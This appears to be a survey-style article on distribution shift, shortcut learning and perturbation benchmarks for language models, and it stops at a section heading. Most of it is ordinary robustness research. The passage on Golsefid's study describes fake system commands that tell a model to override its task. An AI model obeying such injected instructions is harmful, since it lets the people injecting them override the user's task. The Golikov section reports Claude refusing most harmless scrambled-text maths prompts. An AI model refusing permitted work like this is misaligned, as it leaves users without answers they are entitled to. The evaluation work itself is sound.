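# Research directions for making language models robust to distribution shift and surface-level reasoning failures

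## What distribution shift and shortcuts are, and the research programme they prompted

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It is a common problem for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, translation systems and text classifiers. A model that scores well on a test can do markedly worse on texts of another genre, topic or date. Sometimes accuracy falls when only the wording of a problem changes. Researchers who study robustness try to explain and predict these losses, and to train models that avoid them.

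Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well across a very large collection of books, web pages and code. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as labelled film reviews. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Since each stage has its own data, a text can resemble the data from one stage but not another.

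For decades researchers tested language systems on random splits of a dataset, training on one part and testing on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, reports that scores on one such test, the GLUE suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to more than 90 within a year. Over the same period, other studies found that models with top scores failed on new genres, longer inputs, or slightly different formulations of the same task.

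### How a distribution can change

Treat each example as an input *x* with a right answer *y*. A data distribution gives every such pair a probability, *p(x, y)*, and this probability splits into two factors:

*p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)*

The first factor describes how often each input occurs, and the second describes the task, meaning which answer is right for a given input. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. Training minimises the average error on a sample. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, this average approaches the expected error in use as the sample grows, provided the distribution stays the same. If the distribution changes, low training error no longer gives the same assurance of low error in use.

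In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses IMDb film reviews as the original data and customer reviews as the shifted data. The topics and vocabulary are new, but a review that praises its subject is still labelled positive. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how developers who know both input distributions can compensate by weighting each training example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This weighting cannot help with inputs that the training data never contained.

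In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Consider a spam filter that catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary mail. When half of all messages are spam, about 95% of the messages it flags are spam. If spam falls to 5% of all messages, that share drops below half, even though the filter's two error rates haven't changed.

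Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, *p(y | x)*. Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and a compliment in a review of mascara. Time has the same effect on facts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for: a model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Better reasoning would not repair this, because the model lacks the information. Sometimes more context does. If the input names the product under review, the software complaint and the mascara compliment are no longer the same input, and the contradiction disappears. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Hupkes and colleagues call a changed *p(y | x)* "label shift", a name that the other works cited here keep for changed label frequencies.)

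Monitoring only unlabelled inputs can detect some of these changes but not others. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with models for tabular data rather than text. When the researchers permuted the class labels of a test batch and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed, but their monitor responded no more than it did to unshifted data. Skewing the class proportions instead barely changed accuracy, yet the monitor reacted wherever the mix of inputs had changed substantially. The first result carries over to language in principle, because identical inputs contain no information about whether the correct labels have changed.

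The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the shifted data. A classifier that is right on 90% of film reviews and 82% of customer reviews has a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap does not show why accuracy fell, since the customer reviews may be harder for any reader to classify.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts have received more attention than any other cause of failure under distribution shift. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same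 layout but performed at chance when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. Shape, size and position all predicted the label in the original images, so no test on images from the same source could have shown which one the network used.

The best-known shortcut in language is word overlap. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by parsing the sentences or by noticing that they share nearly all their words. But a model that relies on word overlap would also wrongly conclude that the same premise implies "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this shortcut on MNLI, a standard training set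 for the task. Among the training pairs to which it applies, they found 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it gives the right answer for about 89% of them.

Suppose two labels are equally common and word overlap predicts the right one in 90% of training pairs. One model uses only overlap. Another relies instead on the sentences' meaning, which it interprets imperfectly, and is right 88% of the time regardless of overlap.

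| Test pairs | Overlap-only model | Model that ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data: overlap right in 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Overlap uninformative: right in 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Overlap reversed: right in 10% | 10% | 88% |

The overlap-only model has a robustness gap of 40 points on the second set of pairs and 80 on the third. On the first set, it is more accurate than the other model despite its shortcut, so a developer who chose between the two on in-distribution accuracy would pick the wrong one.

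A given pair of sentences has the same label in every row, and only the share of misleading pairs grows, so this is covariate shift. But the relation between *overlap* and the label changes completely. A model that reduces each pair to its overlap therefore faces what amounts to a new task, which is how a change in inputs alone can do so much harm.

Training offers weak protection against shortcuts. If the overlap rule gives the right label for nine pairs in ten, only the remaining tenth can teach the model anything better. Even some of those pairs may not help. McCoy and colleagues noticed that 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second crude rule, that negation means contradiction, which would leave only 128 pairs, about 5% of the total, as evidence against overlap. Larger datasets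 do not reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist in very large datasets because many of them reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly appearing on grass. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* relays an argument by Reizinger and colleagues that even language models with the same test loss after fine-tuning can act very differently on real tasks.

A surface-level reasoning failure is an error caused by wording, format or familiarity, on a problem whose logic the model can otherwise handle. Shortcuts can explain some of these failures. If a model solves a word problem by recognising a familiar phrase, a paraphrase removes that cue and the model gets the answer wrong. The rewording is a small distribution shift. Such failures can also have other causes, such as a typo that splits a word into unfamiliar pieces. Many errors under distribution shift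 are not surface-level failures. An outdated answer about Messi, for example, reflects a gap in knowledge. To establish a surface-level failure, an experimenter has to show that the model can solve the problem in one form and that the new form leaves the logic intact.

Small edits can change meaning, so the requirement that the logic stay intact is easy to violate. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) starts from the phrases "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe different journeys. It criticises existing data on grounds similar to the criticism of MNLI. In a large set of question pairs from Quora, 80% of the pairs with high word overlap but different word order are paraphrases, so a model can learn to treat shared words as shared meaning. Robustness therefore cannot mean giving the same answer whenever two inputs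 look alike. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reflects this in its formal definition, which combines the error on the original input, the error on the perturbed input and the distance between the two results. The error on the perturbed input is measured against that input's own right answer, which may differ from the original one. Consistency alone would be a poor goal because a model can be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

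### The problem of unknown pretraining data

Studying distribution shift requires knowing what the training distribution was. This is trivial for the star-and-moon network but close to impossible for a model pretrained on much of the public web, because the collection is too large to inspect and developers often do not disclose it. A test that looks unusual may have been in the training data word for word. In 2022, Hupkes and colleagues used the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without verifying that training and test data differ. One of their examples is BIG-Bench, a benchmark with several tasks meant to measure generalisation in models whose training data were not public. The later survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues still lists data leakage, the presence of test material in the training data, as an obstacle to evaluation.

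Some researchers avoid the problem by controlling the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no misspellings. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. They feed the text to the model letter by letter so that a typo cannot change how the text is split into tokens. This lets them define exactly what counts as "out-of-distribution" and adjust the size of the shift. However, the model is trained only on children's stories, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a large commercial system.

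For large models, researchers use substitutes, the oldest of which is to fine-tune on one kind of text and test on another. Pretraining may have covered both kinds, so the experiment measures only how far the effects of fine-tuning extend to other text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that, on the BOSS benchmark, fine-tuning on a full dataset generally gave the best results on in-distribution examples, whereas models that only saw worked examples in the prompt did better on out-of-distribution ones. This suggests that fine-tuning can make a model narrower even after vast pretraining.

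Controlled edits define the shift relative to a particular question instead of a corpus. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), one edit adds a fifth option to a four-option mathematics question, stating that the correct answer is A when it is D. Other edits lengthen a passage of 10 to 64 words to 128 words, or rephrase the instruction. The main advantage of this method is that comparing scores before and after the edit requires no knowledge of pretraining, though interpreting the difference still requires some. If the model had memorised the original question, its first score was inflated, and the drop reflects lost familiarity as well as any difficulty with the edit.

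Another substitute is material written after the training data was collected. Hupkes and colleagues list such work on language modelling, question answering and named-entity recognition in social media. A text written after training ended cannot have been in the training set, although a very similar older text may have been. Later material also mixes two kinds of shift, new facts and new wording, and an error may come from either. The material no longer serves this purpose for later models that have trained on it.

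### Štefánik's proposal of 2022

One early attempt to turn these worries into a research programme is Štefánik's (2022) thesis proposal, *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*. Štefánik attributes the known flaws of language models to a preference for simple surface relations over the full meaning of a problem, and considers weak generalisation outside the training domain their common root. The proposal's two research questions are whether one can estimate a model's performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data without collecting labels or asking experts, and whether one can adjust training to improve that performance.

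The first question arises because both ways of evaluating a model on a new domain have drawbacks. With labelled examples from that domain, a developer can measure accuracy directly, but may not know whether the examples represent every domain in which people will use the model, and in the right proportions. A generalisation estimate, a number computed without labels from the target data, avoids the need to choose such a sample but is less accurate. Štefánik surveys many candidates. Some are properties of the trained network, such as sharpness, which is how much the model's loss rises when its weights are changed slightly. Others are based on the model's outputs, such as its confidence. The concept-shift result for tabular models shows a limit of these estimates, which cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. A positive answer to the first question therefore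 has to assume that the task itself does not change.

The link to the second question is the inference that if a measure tracks generalisation, adding it to the training objective as a penalty should make the model generalise better. Štefánik had some evidence for this, because several measures from the literature, including sharpness, had already been used as training objectives with reported gains. He also suggested that a measure with only a modest correlation with generalisation might still improve training.

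The step from measuring a quantity to optimising it is the weakest point in the argument. Two quantities can rise and fall together across a set of models because a third, such as the learning rate, drives both, and lowering one directly would then leave the other unchanged. A penalty can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to how well the penalised quantity works as a predictor. Whether a quantity is a good predictor and whether optimising it improves a model therefore need separate experiments, and success in one is weak evidence about the other.

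The proposal planned separate experiments. For estimation, Štefánik would compute established measures (sharpness, the variance of gradients, and the spectral complexity of the weights) on pretrained language models and correlate them with measured out-of-distribution performance across tasks, domains and model types. The earlier studies had used relatively small image networks trained from scratch, and he acknowledged that the measures might behave differently after pretraining and fine-tuning. He also wanted measures with a linguistic meaning, such as whether a classifier's output stays coherent when a negation is added to the input.

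The measures that did well would become penalties or additional objectives in training. Another planned objective would have the model identify each text's domain, to expose biases specific to that domain. He chose PAWS and HANS to evaluate classifiers. McCoy and colleagues built HANS from sentence pairs for which word overlap and related rules give the wrong answer. High-scoring models from 2019 did badly on both test sets. A translation model would be trained on film subtitles and tested on news articles. He would also estimate the probability of a critical error in its output, meaning a mistranslation with consequences for health, safety or law. He conceded that even this design samples generalisation at only a few points, because some properties of the chosen domains remain uncontrolled.

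The proposal is dated because its "large language models" are mostly models that a researcher fine-tunes for a single task, with access to the weights and the fine-tuning data. With that access, researchers could compute sharpness and define "outside the training domain" in a usable way. Outsiders can do neither with a closed commercial model that has gone through undisclosed pretraining and several rounds of reinforcement learning. They can vary its inputs and compare its answers, but only the developer can inspect the weights.

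## Which surface changes still break reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before answering. The best ones get close to full marks on standard mathematics tests, and perturbation tests check whether they still score as well when a problem's text changes but its logic does not. In studies from 2025 and 2026, paraphrases and padding hardly affect the stronger models, but scrambled letters and typing errors still greatly reduce some models' accuracy. Much of this loss has causes other than faulty reasoning, so the test's design matters as much as the score.

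### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test changes a problem in a controlled way and compares a model's answers before and after. Many tests start from a template, a problem with blanks for its names and numbers, such as "Mia buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c* pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The formula *ab − c* gives the answer for any values, so a program can produce hundreds of versions with their answers.

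The experimenter then makes one edit at a time. New names, a paraphrase or an extra sentence about the colour of the pencils should not change the answer. New numbers do change it, and the formula gives the new answer. Someone has to check that the edited problem still has exactly one right answer, and often it does not. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model write variants of 100 grade-school problems. Automatic checks for faults such as a lost number or a changed meaning rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates, about a fifth. Language models also carried out many of those checks, and Golsefid lists human review of a sample as future work.

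The comparison should be paired, question by question. Let *lost* be the number of questions that a model gets right before the edit and wrong after it, *gained* the number that go the other way, and *n* the total. Then:

*drop = (lost − gained) / n*

*standard error ≈ √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n*

If editing the questions on a 100-question test turns 12 of a model's right answers wrong and 4 of its wrong answers right, its accuracy falls by 8 points with a standard error of about 4, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 16 points. If the edits turn 8 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the drop is the same but the standard error is below 3. Some answers would change without any edit because models usually pick their words partly at random, so a careful experimenter also runs the original questions several times.

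Even a drop that is clearly not chance has several possible causes, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut use: the edit removes a cue that the model relied on | Train a model on data where the cue predicts the answer, then test it where cue and content disagree |
| Recall of a known problem | Alter a famous problem so that its answer changes, and count the replies that give the old answer |
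| Tokenisation: the edit breaks words into unfamiliar pieces | Compare with an edit of equal length that keeps the words whole |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| A harder or different task: the edit adds work or destroys information | Ask the model only to restore the original text, and check whether people can solve the edited version |
| Token limit: the model runs out of space before it answers | Raise the limit and report how many answers reach it |

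The first three produce surface-level reasoning failures. A refusal may be a serious fault in a product, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. In the last two cases, the experimenter may have made a competent model look incompetent.

### From one irrelevant clause to a curve

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) is a well-known test of this kind. It turns 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, into templates and fills them with new details. One variant adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the pencil problem, the clause might say that five of the pencils are shorter than the rest. Golsefid reports that adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. A model that subtracts the five short pencils is applying a rule that usually works, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the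 answer.

Golsefid tested four models on the same 100 problems: OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and its reasoning model o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's phi4-mini, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Irrelevant sentences made little difference to three of them, but gpt-4o-mini fell from 89% on the original problems to 68% on a score that gives heavier edits more weight.

The results for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both newer than GSM-Symbolic, look better than those from 2024, but the comparison is loose. The prompts differed, and Golsefid kept only sentences that a judge model had approved as irrelevant, which may be less misleading than clauses designed to mislead. The problems also kept their original numbers, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model that had memorised a problem could answer correctly despite the extra sentences. Testing with new numbers,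 as GSM-Symbolic did, might reveal a weakness that memorisation would hide.

The main aim of Golsefid's study was to replace a single drop with a curve. Each type of edit comes in five levels. For most types, a formula sets the level from the finished text, so the level reflects what the generator produced and not what it was asked for:

*severity = 1 − 2M / T*

Here *M* is the number of matching characters in the original and edited texts, and *T* is their combined length. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on unedited problems. For o4-mini, which scores 98% on them, the accuracy threshold is about 78%.

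| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Misspellings and noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding with related material | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
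| Question made unanswerable | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-4o-mini score only five points apart on the original problems, but their results across the surface changes differ sharply, and a single average would not show this.

The last two rows should be read differently from the rest. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a fake system command telling the model to override its task, and a model that obeys one may be failing to judge which instructions to follow, not failing at arithmetic. In the final row, the right response is to point out that the question has no answer. Its five levels are different kinds of flaw, such as missing information or an invented source, with no natural order of severity. This affects the overall curve, where o4-mini falls from 98% to 65% at level 5. Most of that drop comes from questions with an impossible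 premise, which three of the four models flagged only 7–8% of the time, so it does not show that accuracy collapses under heavy but ordinary rewording.

The collapse points are also approximate. Each combination of edit and level has fewer than 130 tests on average, all drawn from the same 100 problems, so a score near the threshold has a standard error of about 4 points. One more or fewer wrong answer could move a collapse point by a whole level.

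### Reversible scrambling of competition problems

Grade-school problems leave strong models little room to fail. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, a demanding American competition for secondary-school students. They applied 13 changes to the text, all of which a program can undo exactly:

- Three substitute or add words. One puts "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers, one replaces words with their opposites, and one wraps words in meaningless labels. The last two come with a glossary.
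- Three mix the problem with a second one, alternating by line, by word or by single character. The model has to solve only the first.
- Three reverse something: the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters inside each word.
- Four write the text into a grid, where it runs in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along the rows or columns.

For every change except the double negation, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the text before solving the problem. Golikov and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from each of three proprietary models and sixteen from each of five open-weight models, with a limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

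On average across the 13 changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and the smaller Nemotron-7B lost 53%. The losses varied widely from one change to another. All the models did fairly well with the substituted words, which are the closest of the 13 to ordinary rewording. The open-weight models failed on the reversals and the grids, and some scored 0% when the change separated words into single characters. The direction of the text in the grid also affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked down the columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% along the rows and about 1% down the columns.

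Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They say the changes are trivial for a person with pen and paper and keep the difficulty constant. However, copying a few hundred characters out of a grid takes effort, and a single mistake can corrupt the problem. A model that fails may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well about incorrectly restored text. The experimenters could distinguish these cases by scoring the restored text separately, then comparing accuracy on the problems each model restored perfectly. Letting the models run code would also help, since a few lines of Python can undo each change.

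The token limit makes the result even harder to interpret, because the benchmark counts any answer that reaches it as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B scored 0% and its answers averaged 27,000 tokens. The limit is 32,000, so as many as five in six answers could have reached it. Golikov and colleagues describe such output as unproductive looping, which is plausible, but only a test with a higher limit would show whether some of those answers would have arrived at a solution. The limit cannot explain Qwen3's failure on the column grid, where answers averaged 13,000 tokens. At most about 40% of them can have reached the limit, yet only 1% were right.

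Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.6's drop to another cause, its refusal of most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that safety training leads the model to treat scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, but they did not test this. The 52% is a fair measure of how often a user with such a prompt would go without an answer, but it can't be used to compare Claude's reasoning with Qwen3's, even though their averages are only five points apart.

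#### Several problems in one context

To remove the need for decoding, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. Each sequence was limited to 128,000 tokens in total. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the final problem as more problems came before it. The proprietary models lost less accuracy, but because of cost they were tested only on a single problem and a sequence of four.

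Golikov and colleagues argue that material left over from the earlier problems interferes with a model's reasoning on the last one, and that future models should be able to clear their working between steps. They point to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In three of the open-weight models, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last.

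The loss of accuracy is a useful finding because the final problem had not changed. The explanation is less certain. Some attention to earlier text is normal and may be harmless, and the study did not test whether removing it restores accuracy. The length of the text could also cause the loss, or the earlier problems could have used up the token budget. A better test would place an equal amount of unrelated prose before the last problem, and would also compare clearing the earlier working with leaving it in place.

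### Typing errors

Typing errors are more common in users' prompts than problems written around the edge of a rectangle. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in a tenth of the words in each prompt. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and a swap exchanges two adjacent characters. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact.

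Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four test sets, with three random seeds. Fillers had almost no effect. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard noise and to 56.9% with swaps, but stayed at 84% with fillers. Larger size gave partial protection. On smaller samples, Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point on GSM8K with keyboard noise and 13 with swaps.

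Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off and then set to high. The test sets were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues).

| Accuracy, clean → keyboard noise | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 → 77 | 89 → 70 |
| PIQA | 95 → 79 | 91 → 83 |
| HellaSwag | 83 → 77 | 86 → 63 |
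| GSM8K | 97 → 93 | 96 → 87 |
| Average drop | 9.3 points | 14.7 points |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the damage, perhaps because a misread word carries through more steps of working. But each cell in the table covers only 100 questions at one noise level, and they give no confidence intervals for these results. If the four averages are treated as independent samples of 400 questions each, the extra loss of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 3.5 and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +12. The true interval is probably narrower, since the same questions should appear in every condition, but calculating it would require the results for each question.

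The results also differ across the four test sets. On PIQA, thinking halved the loss. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag, and without it the extra loss with thinking on averages less than 2 points. With swapped letters, the average loss was again larger with thinking on (8.7 points against 5.0), including 23 points against 15 on GSM8K. This adds some support for the idea that thinking increases the loss, but it comes from the same 400 questions. There is good evidence that thinking does not protect GPT-5.4 from typing errors, but it is still a hypothesis that thinking makes their effect worse.

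#### Broken words and lost numbers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to tokenisation. A misspelt word no longer matches the tokens in a model's vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into rare fragments. Among 4,160 cases that the open-weight models had first answered correctly, the amount of fragmentation was the best single predictor of a later error, and controlling for added length strengthened the relationship. A direct comparison on 500 GSM8K questions gives weaker support for this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard noise and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference well within sampling error. It scored 68.2% with swaps, higher than with padding, although swaps broke up the words just as much as keyboard noise did.

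The text an error hits seems to matter more than the number of fragments the error creates. In 237 GSM8K cases with swaps, right answers turned wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Zhu and colleagues then tested problems containing an irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28), while swaps in an equally long irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5 (−1.2 to 6.2). This is the strongest experiment in the study because the two conditions differ only in where the errors fall.

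The main test also has a flaw. A swap that turns 48 into 84 leaves a readable question with a different right answer, but the answer key keeps the old one, so a perfect solver would be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover such a number from the corrupted text, but they still count the case as a loss of robustness. An unknown part of the GSM8K drop therefore comes from lost information. Repair tools can't recover that information either. A spell-checker recovered 13% of the loss from keyboard noise on GSM8K but made the loss from swaps worse.

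An experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears on the attention explanation for sequences of problems. They ran four models on corrupted GSM8K questions and replaced parts of the models' internal computation with values from the clean versions. Restoring only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further in three of the four models. Restoring both attention and word representations recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy, also in three of the four. With 100 questions per model, the estimates are imprecise, but the result is a reason not to treat misplaced attention as a cause on its own. Golikov and colleagues would need a similar intervention to support their account.

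### Do the two studies of GPT-5.4 conflict?

GPT-5.4 lost 3% when Golikov and colleagues scrambled entire competition problems, but 14.7 points when Zhu and colleagues put one wrong letter into every tenth word of much easier questions.

Scrambling, however, preserves every character and the prompt explains how to undo it, whereas typing errors destroy information that the model then has to guess. A model that is excellent at following a decoding rule may not be especially good at guessing. The studies also used different test sets and settings. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 only at its highest reasoning level and did not compare it with thinking off. Their result therefore cannot contradict the claim that thinking makes typing errors more harmful. It does rule out the broader claim that extended reasoning makes GPT-5.4 fragile to surface changes in general.

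The noise results from Golsefid fit this reading. The edits could corrupt words but had to preserve every number the answer depended on, and neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more than a point on the weighted score. The support is indirect because the models were different and a language model wrote the noise. Lost numbers probably don't explain the 23 points that GPT-5.4 lost on HellaSwag with thinking on, because those questions rarely depend on arithmetic. Researchers should repeat that test with more questions before basing a theory on the result.

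An inexpensive experiment could test whether accumulated misreadings explain why thinking increases the accuracy loss from noise. It would apply the same keyboard noise to GSM8K and AIME problems, once with the numbers protected and once without, and run GPT-5.4 on both versions with thinking off and on. Sampling several answers per question would separate the effect of the noise from ordinary variation. If thinking still increased the loss with the numbers protected, accumulated misreadings would be a more likely explanation. Newer models would need the same test, since these scores don't automatically carry over from one release to the next.

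### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

Most of the edits so far were meant to leave the answer unchanged. Testing for recall requires a problem that looks familiar but has a new answer. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand. In one, a man who must measure out four litres of water already has a jug containing exactly four, so he doesn't need to pour anything. The researchers call an answer "phantom recall" when it repeats the well-known solution where it no longer applies.

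The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 89 of the 149 variants, or 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as nearly perfect. If the variants were independent, the margin of error on o3's score would be about 8 points either way, but it is larger because many variants share a parent puzzle. The scores are for an earlier generation of models, dating from October 2024 to May 2025.

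Reasoning seems to help here. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared pairs of models puzzle by puzzle and counted the variants that only one model in the pair got right. The count was 48 for o3 and 3 for GPT-4o, and 33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 for 2.5 Flash. It was 37 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that chance could explain. Because each pair consists of two separate models, the advantage may come from improvements other than reasoning. A cleaner test would switch thinking on and off within one model, as Zhu and colleagues did.

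Some answers in the key are disputable. In one variant, "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is the probability that two of them collide. The key's answer is zero, because all the ants walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude each answered three quarters, which is the solution to the original puzzle, where every ant chooses a direction at random. This looks like recall, but the variant's wording makes little sense, and one reply explicitly treated it as a slip for "randomly pick a direction". In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The key's answer is that the dog is bald, and graders were instructed to reject the answer that the river was frozen, however plausible.

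The strongest sign of recall is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original puzzle. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors are of this kind, and neither does the study's classification of reasoning steps by logical fault, such as an unsupported assumption. Counting these answers, and having people mark ambiguous variants before any model sees them, would measure recall rather than only illustrate it with examples. A simple prompt that forbids memorised solutions and unstated assumptions already helps somewhat, raising the scores of five open-weight models by 5 to 10 points.

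### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Unlike recall of individual problems, a shortcut can affect a whole class of them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical structure with a subject area. In the paper's example, a model might answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" because it understands the question, or because questions with that structure were usually about countries in its training data. In the second case, it might also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?"

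This is hard to test on off-the-shelf models because their training data is largely unknown, so Shaib and colleagues created training data that contained the shortcut. They collected facts from Wikipedia, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, and wrote each type of fact in its own grammatical pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague ("has a fundamental association with") so that only the pattern hinted at the subject area. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on about 21,600 such sentences and tested each on facts written in the pattern of another subject area.

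The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in the pattern of another area. The facts were the same, so missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. Replacing key words with synonyms barely changed the score in the familiar pattern, which rules out memorization of the exact wording as the explanation. Replacing them with antonyms left the score at 93%, even though the antonyms negated the connection. The smaller versions gave similar results.

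However, when the experimenters kept the grammatical pattern but filled it with random words of the right type, accuracy fell to 13%. By their own criteria, a model that relied on the pattern alone should have scored well on this test, so the shortcut seems to need a fluent sentence as well as a familiar structure. The experiment also shows only that a model can learn such a cue when it is almost perfectly reliable in the training data. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training data contains cues that reliable.

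Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for fine-tuning. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with reworded versions of templates they counted as familiar and 36% with the rest. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2.

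The method has a second weakness, which affects the open model too. The study counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model had failed. A template that is simply confusing will probably fail again after a few words change, so some gap between the two groups would appear even in a model without the shortcut. For OLMo-2, templates could instead be sorted by how often they occur in the training data, which would remove this circularity. The study also tested no reasoning models. Repeating the fine-tuning experiment on one, with its chain of thought switched on and off, would show whether extended reasoning helps a model detect a new question in a familiar sentence.

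## Choosing tests that reveal real weaknesses

Developers seldom know what inputs a model will receive, so many check its robustness on a single dataset from outside its training distribution. This check is useful only if a good score predicts good scores on other unfamiliar data. Two studies from 2025 tested this assumption, one by comparing unfamiliar test sets with one another and the other by comparing them with direct measurements of shortcut use. Both found cases where the assumption fails badly.

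### One unfamiliar test set against another

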